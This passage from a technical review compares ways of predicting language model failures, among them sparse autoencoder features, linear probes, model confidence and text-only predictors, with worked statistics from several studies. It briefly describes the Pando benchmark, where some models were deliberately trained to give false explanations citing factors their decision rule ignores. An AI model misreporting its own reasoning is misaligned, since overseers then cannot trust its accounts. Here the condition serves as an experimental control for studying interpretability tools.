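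They also show why several neurons can succeed where one fails. Three neurons in the same layer each responded to the phrase "social security" and to many unrelated phrases. Because the unrelated phrases differed from neuron to neuron, the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from the other word combinations tested. Three neurons can also outperform one for a different reason. A model might represent living female footballers with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for playing football. No single neuron would then predict the category well, even if each had a clear meaning.

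### One SAE feature compared with several

SAEs are supposed to reduce this problem by giving each concept its own feature, so one feature should recover most of what many can. In the GPT-2 small audit, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that the top feature alone had an ROC AUC of 0.839. Adding the next nine features didn't improve on this (0.837), probably because they carry the same information as the first, but using the top 100 raised it to 0.927.

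*AdaptiveK* (2025) gives a more favourable figure for the new type of SAE it introduces. It reports that the most relevant feature alone captures about 82% of the full representation on a set of classification tasks. This appears to be a ratio of accuracies, which makes one feature look better than it is, because random guessing is already right half the time on a balanced task. If all the features together were 95% accurate, the single feature would be 78% accurate, which is only 62% of the way from random guessing to the full score.

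Using fewer features can improve a probe's performance when the test data differ from the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues took three tasks on which SAE probes had performed poorly under such a shift and asked a language model to rank eight features by relevance. On two of the tasks, keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC on the shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052. They concluded that the third task needed all eight.

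Those gains were small compared with the drop in performance caused by the shift. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the prompts were translated into French. It did not activate on the French phrase at all. A held-out test with English prompts couldn't have revealed this, because held-out data corrects for selection but not for a change in the kind of input.

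### When one feature isn't simple

A feature can effectively duplicate the label. Suppose the target event is a refusal and the pool includes activations from the model's reply. A feature that detects apologies will be active on "I'm sorry" and have an F1 close to 1, but by then the refusal has already begun. Limiting the pool to measurements taken before the reply prevents this. Holte found a related problem in two data sets, each with an attribute that uniquely identified every example, as a patient's name would. A rule based on such an attribute fits the training data perfectly but is useless on new examples, so Holte deleted both attributes.

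A very high score doesn't prove that a feature leaks the outcome. In the voting data, deleting the best attribute lowered 1R's score by 8.4 points, but that attribute was a genuine measurement. The test for a leak is whether someone could have measured the feature before the event, without knowing the outcome.

Another difficulty is that one number can summarise many others. An SAE feature in GPT-2 small is a weighted sum of all 768 numbers in the residual stream, followed by a cut-off. A linear probe's output and an activation's position along any other direction are also single numbers computed from the same 768. Counting inputs therefore isn't enough to identify which of these is a simple baseline.

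It is more useful to classify predictors by how many choices depended on the outcomes than by how many numbers they produce. SAE training sets a feature's weights without knowing which prompts the model will fail, so the outcomes affect only which feature is chosen, whether high or low values predict failure, and the threshold. A probe uses the outcomes to set all 768 weights. With only 300 prompts, some direction will perfectly separate any assignment of failures and successes, unless the activations are arranged in an unusual way. A probe could therefore reach an F1 of 1.0 on its training data even if the outcomes were random, while the best of 24,576 noise features would reach about 0.40. A direction fitted to the outcomes therefore belongs with full probes, even though it produces only one number.

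A single feature can score above chance even when some of the SAE's weights were never trained. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts frozen at random values, then chose the single best feature for tasks such as identifying sentiment or a programming language. At one setting, the fully trained SAE and an SAE with random output directions both had an accuracy of 0.70. An SAE that computed its features from the activations with random weights scored 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

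Korznikov and colleagues attribute these scores partly to the size of the dictionary, since some of its 73,728 features will line up with a concept by chance. Unlike the features in the noise example, a random weighted sum of real activations contains information about the text, so its score can stay high on new data. A high score for one SAE feature therefore shows that the activations contain the information, but is weak evidence that SAE training produced a meaningful unit. Running the same search over randomly weighted features would show how much the training added.

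Correlated features cause a third problem. Several may predict the event almost equally well, so a small change in the data can change which one ranks first. When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the audit with newly generated prompts, feature 17,491 ranked first in only one of five runs. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the sparsest probe may also leave out important neurons, because adding a neuron that repeats one already chosen doesn't improve the probe. They suggest removing the chosen neurons and searching again until no good ones remain.

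The dictionary can also change between training runs. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the same data from different random starting points. They ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In the most affected models, about 47 of the top 50 features had no close match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

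Delisle and Tan trace this to a few extremely large activations, which make one direction account for most of the variation in the residual stream. Each training run splits that direction among a different set of features. When they removed the direction before training, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features had a match. They ranked features by importance to the model's predictions in general, so the features that best predict a particular failure may be more or less stable.

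For a baseline, it matters little if the search selects a different feature each time, as long as the score is stable, because the comparison uses only the score. It matters much more when a researcher wants to name the feature and use it to explain the failure. Repeating the search on random subsets of the training data, and on a second SAE if one is available, shows how often the same feature is selected and how much the score changes when a different one is selected.

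## Testing mechanistic explanations against a single feature

Researchers can use a named feature to explain failures as well as predict them. In the GPT-2 small audit, feature 17,491 has the label "cryptographic keys", and in some of the prompts the object changing hands is "the keys". Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi first explained the failures by saying that the word activates the model's representation of cryptographic keys, and that this interferes with the later steps that should pick the right name. Searching the prompts for the word "keys" predicts the failures just as well as the feature does, so the feature's F1 of 0.792 is weaker evidence for that explanation than it seems.

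### When forecasts do not support an explanation

The case against an explanation like this has three premises:

1. According to the explanation, several parts of the model together produce a behaviour.
2. The evidence for the explanation is that it forecasts the behaviour well.
3. One of those parts, or one surface cue in the input, forecasts the behaviour equally well.

If the full explanation and a one-feature rule make the same forecast for every input, each correct forecast supports both equally. A result favours one hypothesis over another only if it was more likely under the first, so these forecasts do not support the rest of the explanation.

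A tie with a single-feature baseline does not always count against an explanation. If a researcher claims only that a certain feature marks the inputs a model will get wrong, a tie with that feature doesn't weaken the claim, because the explanation consists of that feature alone. Forecasts may also be only part of the evidence. Wang and colleagues disabled parts of GPT-2 small and measured the effect, and a simple rule that forecast the model's errors equally well would not invalidate those measurements.

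The claim that one feature forecasts failures as well as the explanation does is often the hardest to establish. A rule based on the feature and one based on the explanation can have the same F1 but flag different inputs, so the explanation may account for failures that the feature misses. A small test set can also hide a real difference. The comparison should therefore use held-out data and report the results on inputs where the two rules disagree.

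### A redundant part and an essential one

Suppose a model fails on 80 of 1,000 inputs, and a researcher attributes the failures to two features, A and B, that must both be active.

| Rule | Inputs flagged | Failures caught | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-positive | 1,000 | 80 | 0.080 | 1 | 0.148 |
| A is active | 100 | 76 | 0.760 | 0.950 | 0.844 |
| A and B are active | 96 | 75 | 0.781 | 0.938 | 0.852 |

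A paper that compared the joint rule only with always-positive would report a gain of 0.704 in F1. Feature A alone provides 0.696 of that gain, or 99%, so adding feature B raises F1 by only 0.008.

The two rules disagree on only four inputs, where A is active and B is not. The model failed on one of them and succeeded on three. If it had failed on two, and the joint rule had one fewer hit with its flags otherwise unchanged, the joint rule would have scored 0.841, below A.

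Those four inputs are also the only test of whether B matters. The joint explanation predicts success on all four and is right about three. The near tie arises because B is active on almost every input that activates A, so it isn't evidence against B. The researcher could settle the question by writing 100 new inputs that activate A but not B. If the model failed on about 76 of them, the same rate as for all inputs that activate A, B would be irrelevant. If it failed on only about 25, B would matter a great deal.

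B is essential in the earlier example of a model that fails when exactly one of two features is active. With 1,000 inputs, the four combinations are equally common:

| | B active | B inactive |
|---|---|---|
| A active | 250 successes | 250 failures |
| A inactive | 250 failures | 250 successes |

The rule "A is active" flags 500 inputs, including 250 of the 500 failures, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. The rule "B is active" has the same scores. Always-positive has an F1 of 0.667 at this prevalence, so each feature alone looks worse than a baseline that ignores the input. But the joint rule flags exactly the 500 failures and has an F1 of 1.

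No one-feature explanation could produce those forecasts, so the comparison supports the claim that both parts matter. But a researcher who shortlisted features by their individual scores would have discarded A and B before trying them together. A linear probe would also miss the pattern. A weighted sum of the two features can reach an F1 of at most 0.8, for example by flagging every input on which at least one of them is active.

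A model that beats every single-feature baseline may still not be doing anything sophisticated. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies or contradicts another (the hypothesis). A classifier given only the hypothesis got some examples about a crying boy wrong. Adding the last noun of the premise, "camera", corrected them, because the training data contained similar pairs in which children smile at a camera. The pattern requires both sentences but is only an association between a few words.

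### The word "keys" in the GPT-2 small audit

The audit's prompts used eight objects, including a drink, a book, the ball and the keys. Researchers usually treat such objects as interchangeable, but GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys". For the other seven objects, the failure rate ranged from 0% to 16.2%.

A rule that flags every prompt containing "keys" therefore has the same counts and F1 as feature 17,491, without using an SAE or the model. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe the feature as essentially silent on the other objects, so the two rules must flag the same or very nearly the same prompts.

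This tie removes the evidence for most of the original explanation. The feature clearly responds to the word, but the forecasts give no evidence that the model treats it as a cryptography term or that the feature's activity disrupts the answer. The label may well be accurate for ordinary text, since one language model's description of the feature scored an average of 96 out of 100. But the audit has no prompts about encryption, so it can't distinguish a response to cryptography from a response to the word.

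Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested the causal claim by ablation. They subtracted the feature's contribution from the residual stream at every token position and ran the model again. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy on the "keys" prompts should have risen towards the 92.5% measured on the other prompts. Instead, it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. Accuracy on the other 255 prompts did not change.

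The ablation rules out only the simplest causal account. The damage may already have happened by layer 8, in which case the feature is a by-product and finding the cause would require intervening at an earlier layer. Several features may also share the causal role, so that removing one changes little. The ten features that best separate failures from successes have standardised differences between 2.66 and 2.93, so the removed feature had plenty of possible substitutes.

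Another possible explanation is that GPT-2 small continued many of these prompts with "the", since "The keys to the" is a common phrase. The audit counts that as a failure. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi released the model's predictions, which would show how often this happened.

Their second control compared classifiers that predict failure from SAE features with one that uses the raw residual stream:

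| Input to the classifier | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| Feature 17,491 alone | 0.839 |
| Top 20 SAE features | 0.872 |
| Top 50 SAE features | 0.920 |
| Top 100 SAE features | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 SAE features | 0.933 |
| Raw residual stream (768 numbers) | 0.929 |

The raw numbers predict as well as the top 100 features, so the SAE makes the signal easier to name but does not make the predictions more accurate. The rise from 0.839 to about 0.93 also shows that the word "keys" is not the only sign of failure. If a classifier gives all the "keys" prompts the same top score, an overall ROC AUC of 0.929 implies an ROC AUC of about 0.80 on the remaining 255 prompts, where the word rule is no better than chance.

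The evidence about those other failures is limited because there are only 19. When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the analysis without the "keys" prompts, five features passed their significance test, compared with 146 on the full set, and the largest standardised difference fell from 2.93 to about 1.40. Feature 10,036, which had been more active on successes, was no longer significant. Its label concerns giving and offering, which suits a task about one person handing something to another, and they suggest that the feature offers some support for the known circuit. Its greater activity on successes may instead reflect the absence of "the keys", although it could also have lost significance because the smaller sample hid a real effect.

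The third control repeated the audit with five random seeds. The model failed on 75.0% to 93.3% of the "keys" prompts in every run, so the effect of the word is stable. The top feature was number 7,536 in two runs and numbers 17,491, 10,960 and 19,149 in one run each. With a different seed, the researchers would have found the same behaviour but based their explanation on a different label.

### Reasoning features that respond to a few words

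The same problem affects features that seem to represent more than a word. Researchers often look for "reasoning features" by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with those on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, point out that solutions also contain more words such as "wait" and "let", so a feature could separate the two kinds of text by detecting those words.

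They tested 22 combinations of model, layer and data set. For each one, they took the 100 features with the largest standardised difference in activation between reasoning and ordinary text, and found the words that activated each feature most strongly. They then inserted a few of those words into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, this significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features.

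Those percentages include features with effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations, and Ma and colleagues classified each feature by its strongest result across several ways of inserting the words. In the 14 combinations for their main models, between 23% and 66% of features had a large effect, meaning at least 0.8 standard deviations. Words alone are therefore a serious alternative explanation for many of these features, but not all.

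For the features that did not respond to inserted words, a language model proposed what each one might be detecting and wrote counterexamples. Some were ordinary texts that activated the feature, and others were paraphrases of reasoning that left it nearly inactive. None of the 248 features tested this way met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature, so the result can't show whether a genuine one would pass. Ma and colleagues also say that their findings do not rule out features that mix reasoning with surface cues, or reasoning spread across many features.

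Their mathematical model suggests why SAEs might favour such cues. Suppose activations on reasoning text have one constant component, such as the trace of the word "wait", and another that varies with the content and is spread over many directions. Training penalises an SAE for every feature it uses. In the model, this penalty shrinks each component by a fixed amount, λ/2, and sets anything smaller to zero.

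For example, let the cue have size 1, let the varying part also have a typical total size of 1 spread over 100 directions, and let λ/2 be 0.2. The cue keeps a size of 0.8. The varying part has a typical size of only 0.1 in each direction, so most of it disappears. Their theorem gives an upper limit on the share of its squared size that survives:

√(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = (λ/2) × √(number of directions) / (total size).

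Here u is 2 and the limit is about 5%. In this idealised case the SAE already has the right directions, so the example shows that the sparsity penalty alone can cause the bias, but it doesn't show how strong the bias is in practice.

Ma and colleagues also explain why interventions can mislead. Amplifying a feature that detects "wait" may make a model write "wait" more often, which makes its output look more reflective. This change in style would not show that the feature takes part in reasoning.

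### HalluSAE and the multiple-choice audit

Random features can play the same role as a single feature when a researcher claims to have found the features responsible for a behaviour. In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) present a method for predicting hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements in a model's output. They describe hallucination as a sudden transition in the model's internal state. They measure the squared distance between a text's SAE features and the average for factual texts to find the layers where hallucinated texts begin to move away from that average. In the language model Gemma-2-9B, these were layers 23 to 35.

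They then score each feature in those layers by

activation × v · (u_wrong − u_correct),

where v is the feature's direction and each u is the direction that raises the model's score for one answer token. A high value means that the feature pushes the output from the correct token towards the wrong one. The 100 highest-scoring features go into a logistic regression that predicts whether the text is a hallucination.

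Chen and colleagues describe their chosen features as mechanistically responsible for the errors. They report a ROC AUC of 0.93 for these features, compared with 0.76 for 100 random features from the same layers. Another comparison in the paper used 130 random features from those layers and got 0.71, so the random baseline was not very stable. Some of the chosen features look like they detect surface cues. The samples that activated one feature most strongly all gave 1993 as a wrong answer. A feature that only detects "1993" would show the same pattern if that year appeared mainly in false answers.

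Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller advantage over random features in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*. They studied multiple-choice questions, where they could measure a model's preference as its score for the correct letter minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong letter. They ran two Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, on eight data sets. To separate knowledge from format, they presented each question in three prompt templates and with the answers in up to four orders.

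They adapted HalluSAE to this setting and compared it with random sets of 100 active features. The table gives averages over 32 combinations of data set, model and SAE size. The always-positive scores are calculated from the models' accuracies, with wrong answers as the positive class.

| Predictor of wrong answers | ROC AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE, adapted | 0.775 | 0.674 |
| Random active features | 0.761 | 0.659 |
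| Always-positive | 0.5 | 0.616 |

Random features provide about 95% of HalluSAE's gain in ROC AUC over guessing, so its success as a predictor is almost no evidence that the scoring formula found the features responsible for errors. The original result may still be right, because Nourbakhsh and colleagues used smaller models and a different task, and they applied the method at two fixed layers per model instead of repeating the search for the transition.

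They also screened features for four possible artifacts by measuring how much each feature's activation depends on the letter of the correct answer, the prompt template, the order of the answers, and the topic or wording of the question. They rejected any feature that ranked in the top 20% on at least one of these measures. Of the 711 features that the adapted HalluSAE classifiers used, 679 (95.5%) failed this screen in every setting where the method had selected them.

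That figure needs a baseline too, because the screen is relative. Its four separate top-20% cut-offs must reject between 20% and 80% of all features in any setting, and would reject 59% if the four rankings were independent. The screen rejects more than 80% of HalluSAE's features, so they depend unusually strongly on format or content. But a feature that fails the screen may still play a part in errors. A model may be worse at some topics, and a feature involved in those errors would then be related to the topic.

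Nourbakhsh and colleagues built their own shortlist from features that passed the screen, and intervened on 55 of them one at a time. They set each feature to zero or to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. The table shows how often the model's answer changed, pooled across these five interventions.

| Features and where the researchers changed them | Interventions | Average size of margin shift | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
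|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted, in the question or options | 41,280 | 0.187 | 35 | 36 |
| Random, in the question or options | 28,545 | 0.146 | 8 | 13 |
| Shortlisted, at the last prompt token | 2,500 | 0.154 | 2 | 9 |
| Random, at the last prompt token | 9,950 | 0.237 | 18 | 22 |
| HalluSAE, at the last prompt token | 3,650 | 1.760 | 5 | 9 |

In the question and options, the shortlisted features shifted the margin more than random ones did. They also corrected 0.189% of initially wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random features, and the confidence interval for that difference excludes zero. However, they turned about as many right answers wrong as they corrected. The correction rate also counts each feature–prompt pair up to five times, once for each version of the intervention. When each pair is counted once, 14 of 8,256 pairs (0.17%) produced a correction, compared with 8 of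 5,709 (0.14%) for random features, so most of the advantage disappears.

HalluSAE's features had by far the largest effect on the margin, but they did not correct errors at a detectably higher rate than random features. The two sets are not closely matched, because HalluSAE's features were active on a median of 58% of inputs and the random features on about 0.13%. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the features they studied influence the competition between answers but are not the mechanism behind the errors.

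### What a tie leaves open

An explanation may be true even if a simple rule matches its forecasts. For example, a classifier that saw the hypothesis but not the premise was 35 percentage points more accurate on SNLI, a natural language inference data set, than always choosing the most common label. As *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) explains, such a result shows that the data contain clues to the answer, but not whether a model trained on both sentences uses those clues.

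Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, investigated this with counterfactuals, which are inputs altered to show what a model responds to. According to Lee and colleagues, Srikanth and Rudinger found that models trained on both sentences do not necessarily rely on one-sentence shortcuts, even when their training data contain them. A shortcut that is enough to get the right answer may therefore not be the method the model uses.

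A mechanism may be the reason that a surface cue matters, so the two don't always compete as explanations. If the word "keys" causes GPT-2 small to fail, a correct account of how it does so will predict failure on the prompts that contain the word, and will score the same as a rule that only checks for the word. There can still be evidence for an explanation if it predicts the cue before anyone has seen the cue's effect, as the circuit that Wang and colleagues found did for repeated names. A rule that flags repeated names might predict those errors just as well, but the rule came from their explanation.

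The true mechanism may also be a single feature. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied SAE features that respond to one word and its variants. When they deleted such features, the model's score for the word fell significantly in 178 of the 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer that they tested. If a researcher claims that one of these features helps the model produce the word it responds to, a one-feature predictor tests the whole claim.

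The same experiments show why a failed ablation is weak evidence against a feature. The effect of deletion depended on the SAE family, a set of SAEs trained with the same recipe. In the LlamaScope family, the word returned to within twice its original rank among the model's candidates after 96% to 98% of deletions. Cho and colleagues conclude that these features are locally redundant. Similar redundancy could explain why removing feature 17,491 did not restore the right names, although being necessary for producing a word is different from causing a mistake about who received the keys.

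Some ties can't be broken with the original kind of data, however much of it there is. In the translation example from Lee and colleagues, the neuron behind the masculine article might detect either doctors or men. Every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, so the two readings differ only on new kinds of sentence:

| Person in the sentence | In the training data? | Neuron active if it detects doctors | Neuron active if it detects men |
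|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Woman with another job | Yes | No | No |
| Female doctor | No | Yes | No |
| Man with another job | No | No | Yes |

Both readings would have an F1 of 1 on any sample that resembles the training data. Adding a few unusual inputs might not reveal the difference either. Suppose the neuron detects men, and a test set has 450 sentences about male doctors, 50 about female doctors and 500 about women with other jobs. The doctor reading is wrong about every female doctor, but its F1 is still 0.947. Scoring only the 50 sentences on which the readings disagree would show which one is correct.

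Which reading is correct affects what a developer should do. If the neuron detects doctors, a developer may want to break the link between profession and gender. If it detects men, its role in choosing the article isn't evidence of bias, and disabling it could harm translations of sentences that state the person's gender. Lee and colleagues argue that only forecasts outside the training distribution can show which intervention is justified.

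The two readings of feature 17,491 need the same kind of test. A researcher could write one set of prompts about encryption that never uses the word "keys", and another in which the keys plainly belong to a piano or a house. If the feature represents cryptography, it should be active on the first set and mostly inactive on the second, whereas a feature that responds to the word should show the reverse. Comparing the model's answers on the two sets would show whether failures occur with the word, with the feature's activation or with neither.

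## Stronger comparators: confidence, raw activations and text alone

A predictor can beat the always-positive, random and single-feature baselines and still give an operator no new information. The model's confidence may predict the same failures. A probe on the raw activations may predict them equally well without named features, as it did in the GPT-2 small audit. Someone who reads only the prompt and the model's answers may also predict them equally well. Testing each of these possibilities requires a different comparator.

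| Claim | Comparator | What a tie would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The model's internals contain a warning that its output lacks | The model's confidence in its answer | An operator could use the output probabilities instead |
| Features or circuits improve the forecast | A probe on the raw activations | The features or circuits may make the signal easier to name, but not stronger |
| Looking inside the model helps at all | A capable predictor that sees only text | The text already contained the information that the predictor used |

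### Confidence and ordinary probes

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked whether knowing a model's algorithm for a task helps to forecast its errors. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks:

- IOI
- PriceTag, which asks whether an item's price is between two limits
- RAVEL, which tests the recall of facts
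- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects
- UnlearnHP, which tests whether the model follows an instruction

One comparator was the model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the tokens it generated. Another was a linear probe on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt.

Their own methods start from an algorithm that earlier research identified. For IOI, one step of the algorithm determines whether the answer is the first or second name in the sentence. To find where the model stores this result, they used distributed alignment search, which copies part of the activations from one prompt into another and searches for the directions that change the output as the algorithm predicts.

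The first method, counterfactual simulation, then tests each new prompt in four steps:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and record the stored result, such as "first name".
2. Run the model on a familiar prompt that it answers correctly, but replace the stored result with the recorded one.
3. Check whether the model now gives the answer that the algorithm implies. If the recorded result means "first name", the model should give the first name in the familiar prompt.
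4. Repeat this with several familiar prompts and average the results.

A high average means the recorded result works in many contexts, which suggests that the model is following its usual algorithm on the new prompt. Huang and colleagues assume that the model's answer is probably right when it does so.

Value probing takes less compute. It trains a linear classifier on familiar prompts to predict the stored result from the same directions. A new prompt's score is the probability of the classifier's top prediction. For example, a probability of 0.99 for "first name" predicts that the model will be right, while 0.55 suggests an error. Unlike the ordinary probe, neither method needs examples of wrong answers.

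The table gives the ROC AUC of each method on familiar kinds of input. The averages are calculated from the reported scores.

| Task | Confidence, first tokens | Probe, last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | 0.793 | 0.955 | 0.907 | 0.888 |
| IOI | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 | 0.804 |
| RAVEL | 0.796 | 0.895 | 0.908 | 0.603 |
| MMLU | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
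| UnlearnHP | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.774 |
| Average | 0.803 | 0.883 | 0.904 | 0.773 |

On average, counterfactual simulation beats confidence by 0.10 but beats the ordinary probe by only 0.02. The probe does better on three of the five tasks. So on familiar inputs, knowing the algorithm adds little to what a probe can learn from labelled errors.

The results differ when the prompts are altered. Huang and colleagues changed details that should not affect the answer, such as the currency symbol, the language of the names or the wording of the question. They made two such changes per task, choosing ones that noticeably lowered the model's accuracy. None of the methods could learn from the altered prompts in advance.

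| Method | Average AUC, familiar inputs | Average AUC, altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, first tokens | 0.803 | 0.723 |
| Probe, last prompt token | 0.883 | 0.714 |
| Probe, where the algorithm's result is stored | 0.902 | 0.781 |
| Value probing | 0.773 | 0.745 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.904 | about 0.86 (inferred) |

Huang and colleagues report that counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC by 13.84% "over prior baselines". This wording doesn't specify which baseline they mean or whether the gain is relative. They most likely mean 13.84 percentage points over confidence in the first tokens, the earlier method with the best average, which would put counterfactual simulation at about 0.86. A relative gain would put it at 0.82, which is hard to reconcile with its having the highest score in eight of the ten altered settings.

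The two probes in the table differ only in where they read the activations. Reading them at the location indicated by the algorithm raised the probe's average on altered inputs from 0.714 to 0.781, so part of the benefit comes from knowing where to read them. Nearly two thirds of that gain came from IOI, and there was none on MMLU, where researchers know little about the model's algorithm beyond the multiple-choice format.

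Confidence may also be a stronger comparator than its average suggests. On longer UnlearnHP prompts, the probability of the first tokens had an AUC of 0.626, while the probability of the tokens containing the answer had an AUC of 0.931. Testing only the first tokens would greatly underestimate how well confidence predicts on these prompts.

Counterfactual simulation also requires an already verified algorithm and several runs of the model for each forecast. Representations that strongly affect the answer don't always predict errors well. Huang and colleagues found that some in early layers predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes these representations whether or not its final answer is right.

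### Probes on raw activations

SAE features are calculated from the activations, so they can't contain anything about an input that the activations lack. They can still help if they make the information easier to learn. Kantamneni and colleagues expected this benefit to appear when an ordinary probe has trouble learning, so they tested their 113 data sets under four difficult conditions:

- Data scarcity, with between 2 and 1,024 training examples
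- Class imbalance, with positives making up between 5% and 95% of the data
- Label noise, with up to half of the training labels wrong
- Covariate shift, with test inputs of a different kind from the training inputs, such as translations

They ran five methods on the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B: logistic regression, the same regression after compressing the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. A set this varied is much harder to beat than one probe with default settings.

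The paper measured what SAE probes added to the pool of methods by comparing the test AUC of the method chosen on validation data with and without SAE probes among the candidates. The difference is how much a researcher who already had the other methods would gain from adding SAE probes, and it can be negative. Suppose the best ordinary probe has an AUC of 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, and an SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.87. The researcher would choose the SAE probe and lose 0.02 in test AUC.

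With plenty of balanced data, the selection picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 data sets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. When data were scarce or unbalanced, it picked SAE probes more often, on up to 40 data sets, but the average still didn't improve.

Choosing a method by its validation score makes little sense when the validation data have wrong labels or don't resemble the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression under label noise and covariate shift. The SAE probe did no better with noisy labels and often did worse on shifted data. Kantamneni and colleagues also repeated their core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

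These probes detected properties of text, so the results don't directly concern forecasts of failure. But they suggest that SAE features and raw activations would forecast about equally well. A paper that claims SAE features forecast better should also report a well-tuned probe on the same raw activations.

### Predictors that see only text

A probe on raw activations still uses the model's internals. Testing whether they are necessary requires a predictor that is given only text, and language models can now serve as that predictor.

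An early test of this kind found no benefit from explanations. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, asked GPT-4 to forecast how likely two smaller language models were to answer "yes" to questions on subjects such as moral dilemmas and power seeking. GPT-4 saw ten similar questions with the model's answers. In some conditions it also saw an explanation of each answer:

- A similar question that the model had answered differently
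- The model's own account of its reasoning
- The words that the model's final layer attended to
- The words that most affected the answer, according to a method called integrated gradients

Mills and colleagues scored the forecasts by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the forecast probabilities are from the actual ones, so lower is better. Without explanations, the average was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With explanations, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.10 for the first and from 0.08 to 0.10 for the second, so no type of explanation helped consistently. A logistic regression on the text of the questions scored 0.11 and 0.09, almost as well as GPT-4.

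To check whether GPT-4 could use explanations at all, Mills and colleagues gave it ones they knew to be true, and its forecasts improved. The failure was therefore at least partly due to the explanations.

*Pando* builds a similar check into its design. It uses 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each trained on a randomly generated decision tree about buying a car, choosing a film or detecting a policy violation. Each tree uses one to four of the ten input fields. A third of the models were also trained to explain their answers truthfully, a third to cite fields the tree doesn't use, and a third had no training in explanation.

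GPT-5.1 infers a rule from ten labelled examples and at most one extra source of information, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 new inputs. The table gives the percentage of new answers that each method predicted correctly.

| Information used | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Examples and the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
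| Examples and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Examples and plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Examples and SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Tree search on the ten examples | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Gradients measure how much a small change to each field would affect the answer, and relevance patching refines this measure. Both beat the examples alone in every column. SAE features and circuit tracing did not reliably improve the forecasts, and circuit tracing scored about two points below the examples alone in the first two columns.

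When the models explained themselves truthfully, reading the explanation worked better than any internal tool. To get an explanation, the researchers began the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it continue. If they had tested relevance patching only on these models, with the examples as the only baseline, they would have credited it with a 6.4-point gain, even though asking the model gave a larger one. *Pando* calls this the elicitation confounder.

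The last row is an even stronger comparator, and it uses neither a language model nor model internals. It searches for decision trees that fit the ten examples and combines their votes. Its scores are close to those of plain gradients in every column, and on models with false explanations it is within 0.2 points of relevance patching. Much of the apparent benefit of looking inside the model could therefore have come from using the examples better. However, the tree search has an unusual advantage because it correctly assumes that the hidden rule is a tree. An auditor of an ordinary model wouldn't know the form of the rule.

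*Pando* also includes a theorem that limits how much any tool can add. For the best possible predictors,

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2),

where I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output provides about the model's new answer once the examples, the explanation and the new input are known. If I is zero, the tool can't improve accuracy, however much it reveals about the model in other respects. If I is 0.02, it can add at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points.

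The researchers used the car models to measure what explained the variation in each tool's scores. After allowing for which field it was and its value, whether a field belonged to the hidden rule explained a further 55.5% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but at most 2.1% for the SAE methods. For the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into token predictions, which field it was explained 46.8% of the variation, and whether it belonged to the rule explained only 2.3%. The logit lens mostly showed which fields were in the prompt, and the predictor could already read the prompt.

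### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

*Pando*'s rules are artificial. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran a similar comparison on behaviour that arose naturally in conversations. Their system, CHIVE, works in four stages:

1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, most of them from real users, 30 times each.
2. An investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses.
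3. The investigator edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A separate judge checks that the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function that produces random numbers, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in one of 30, so the misleading names were probably responsible.

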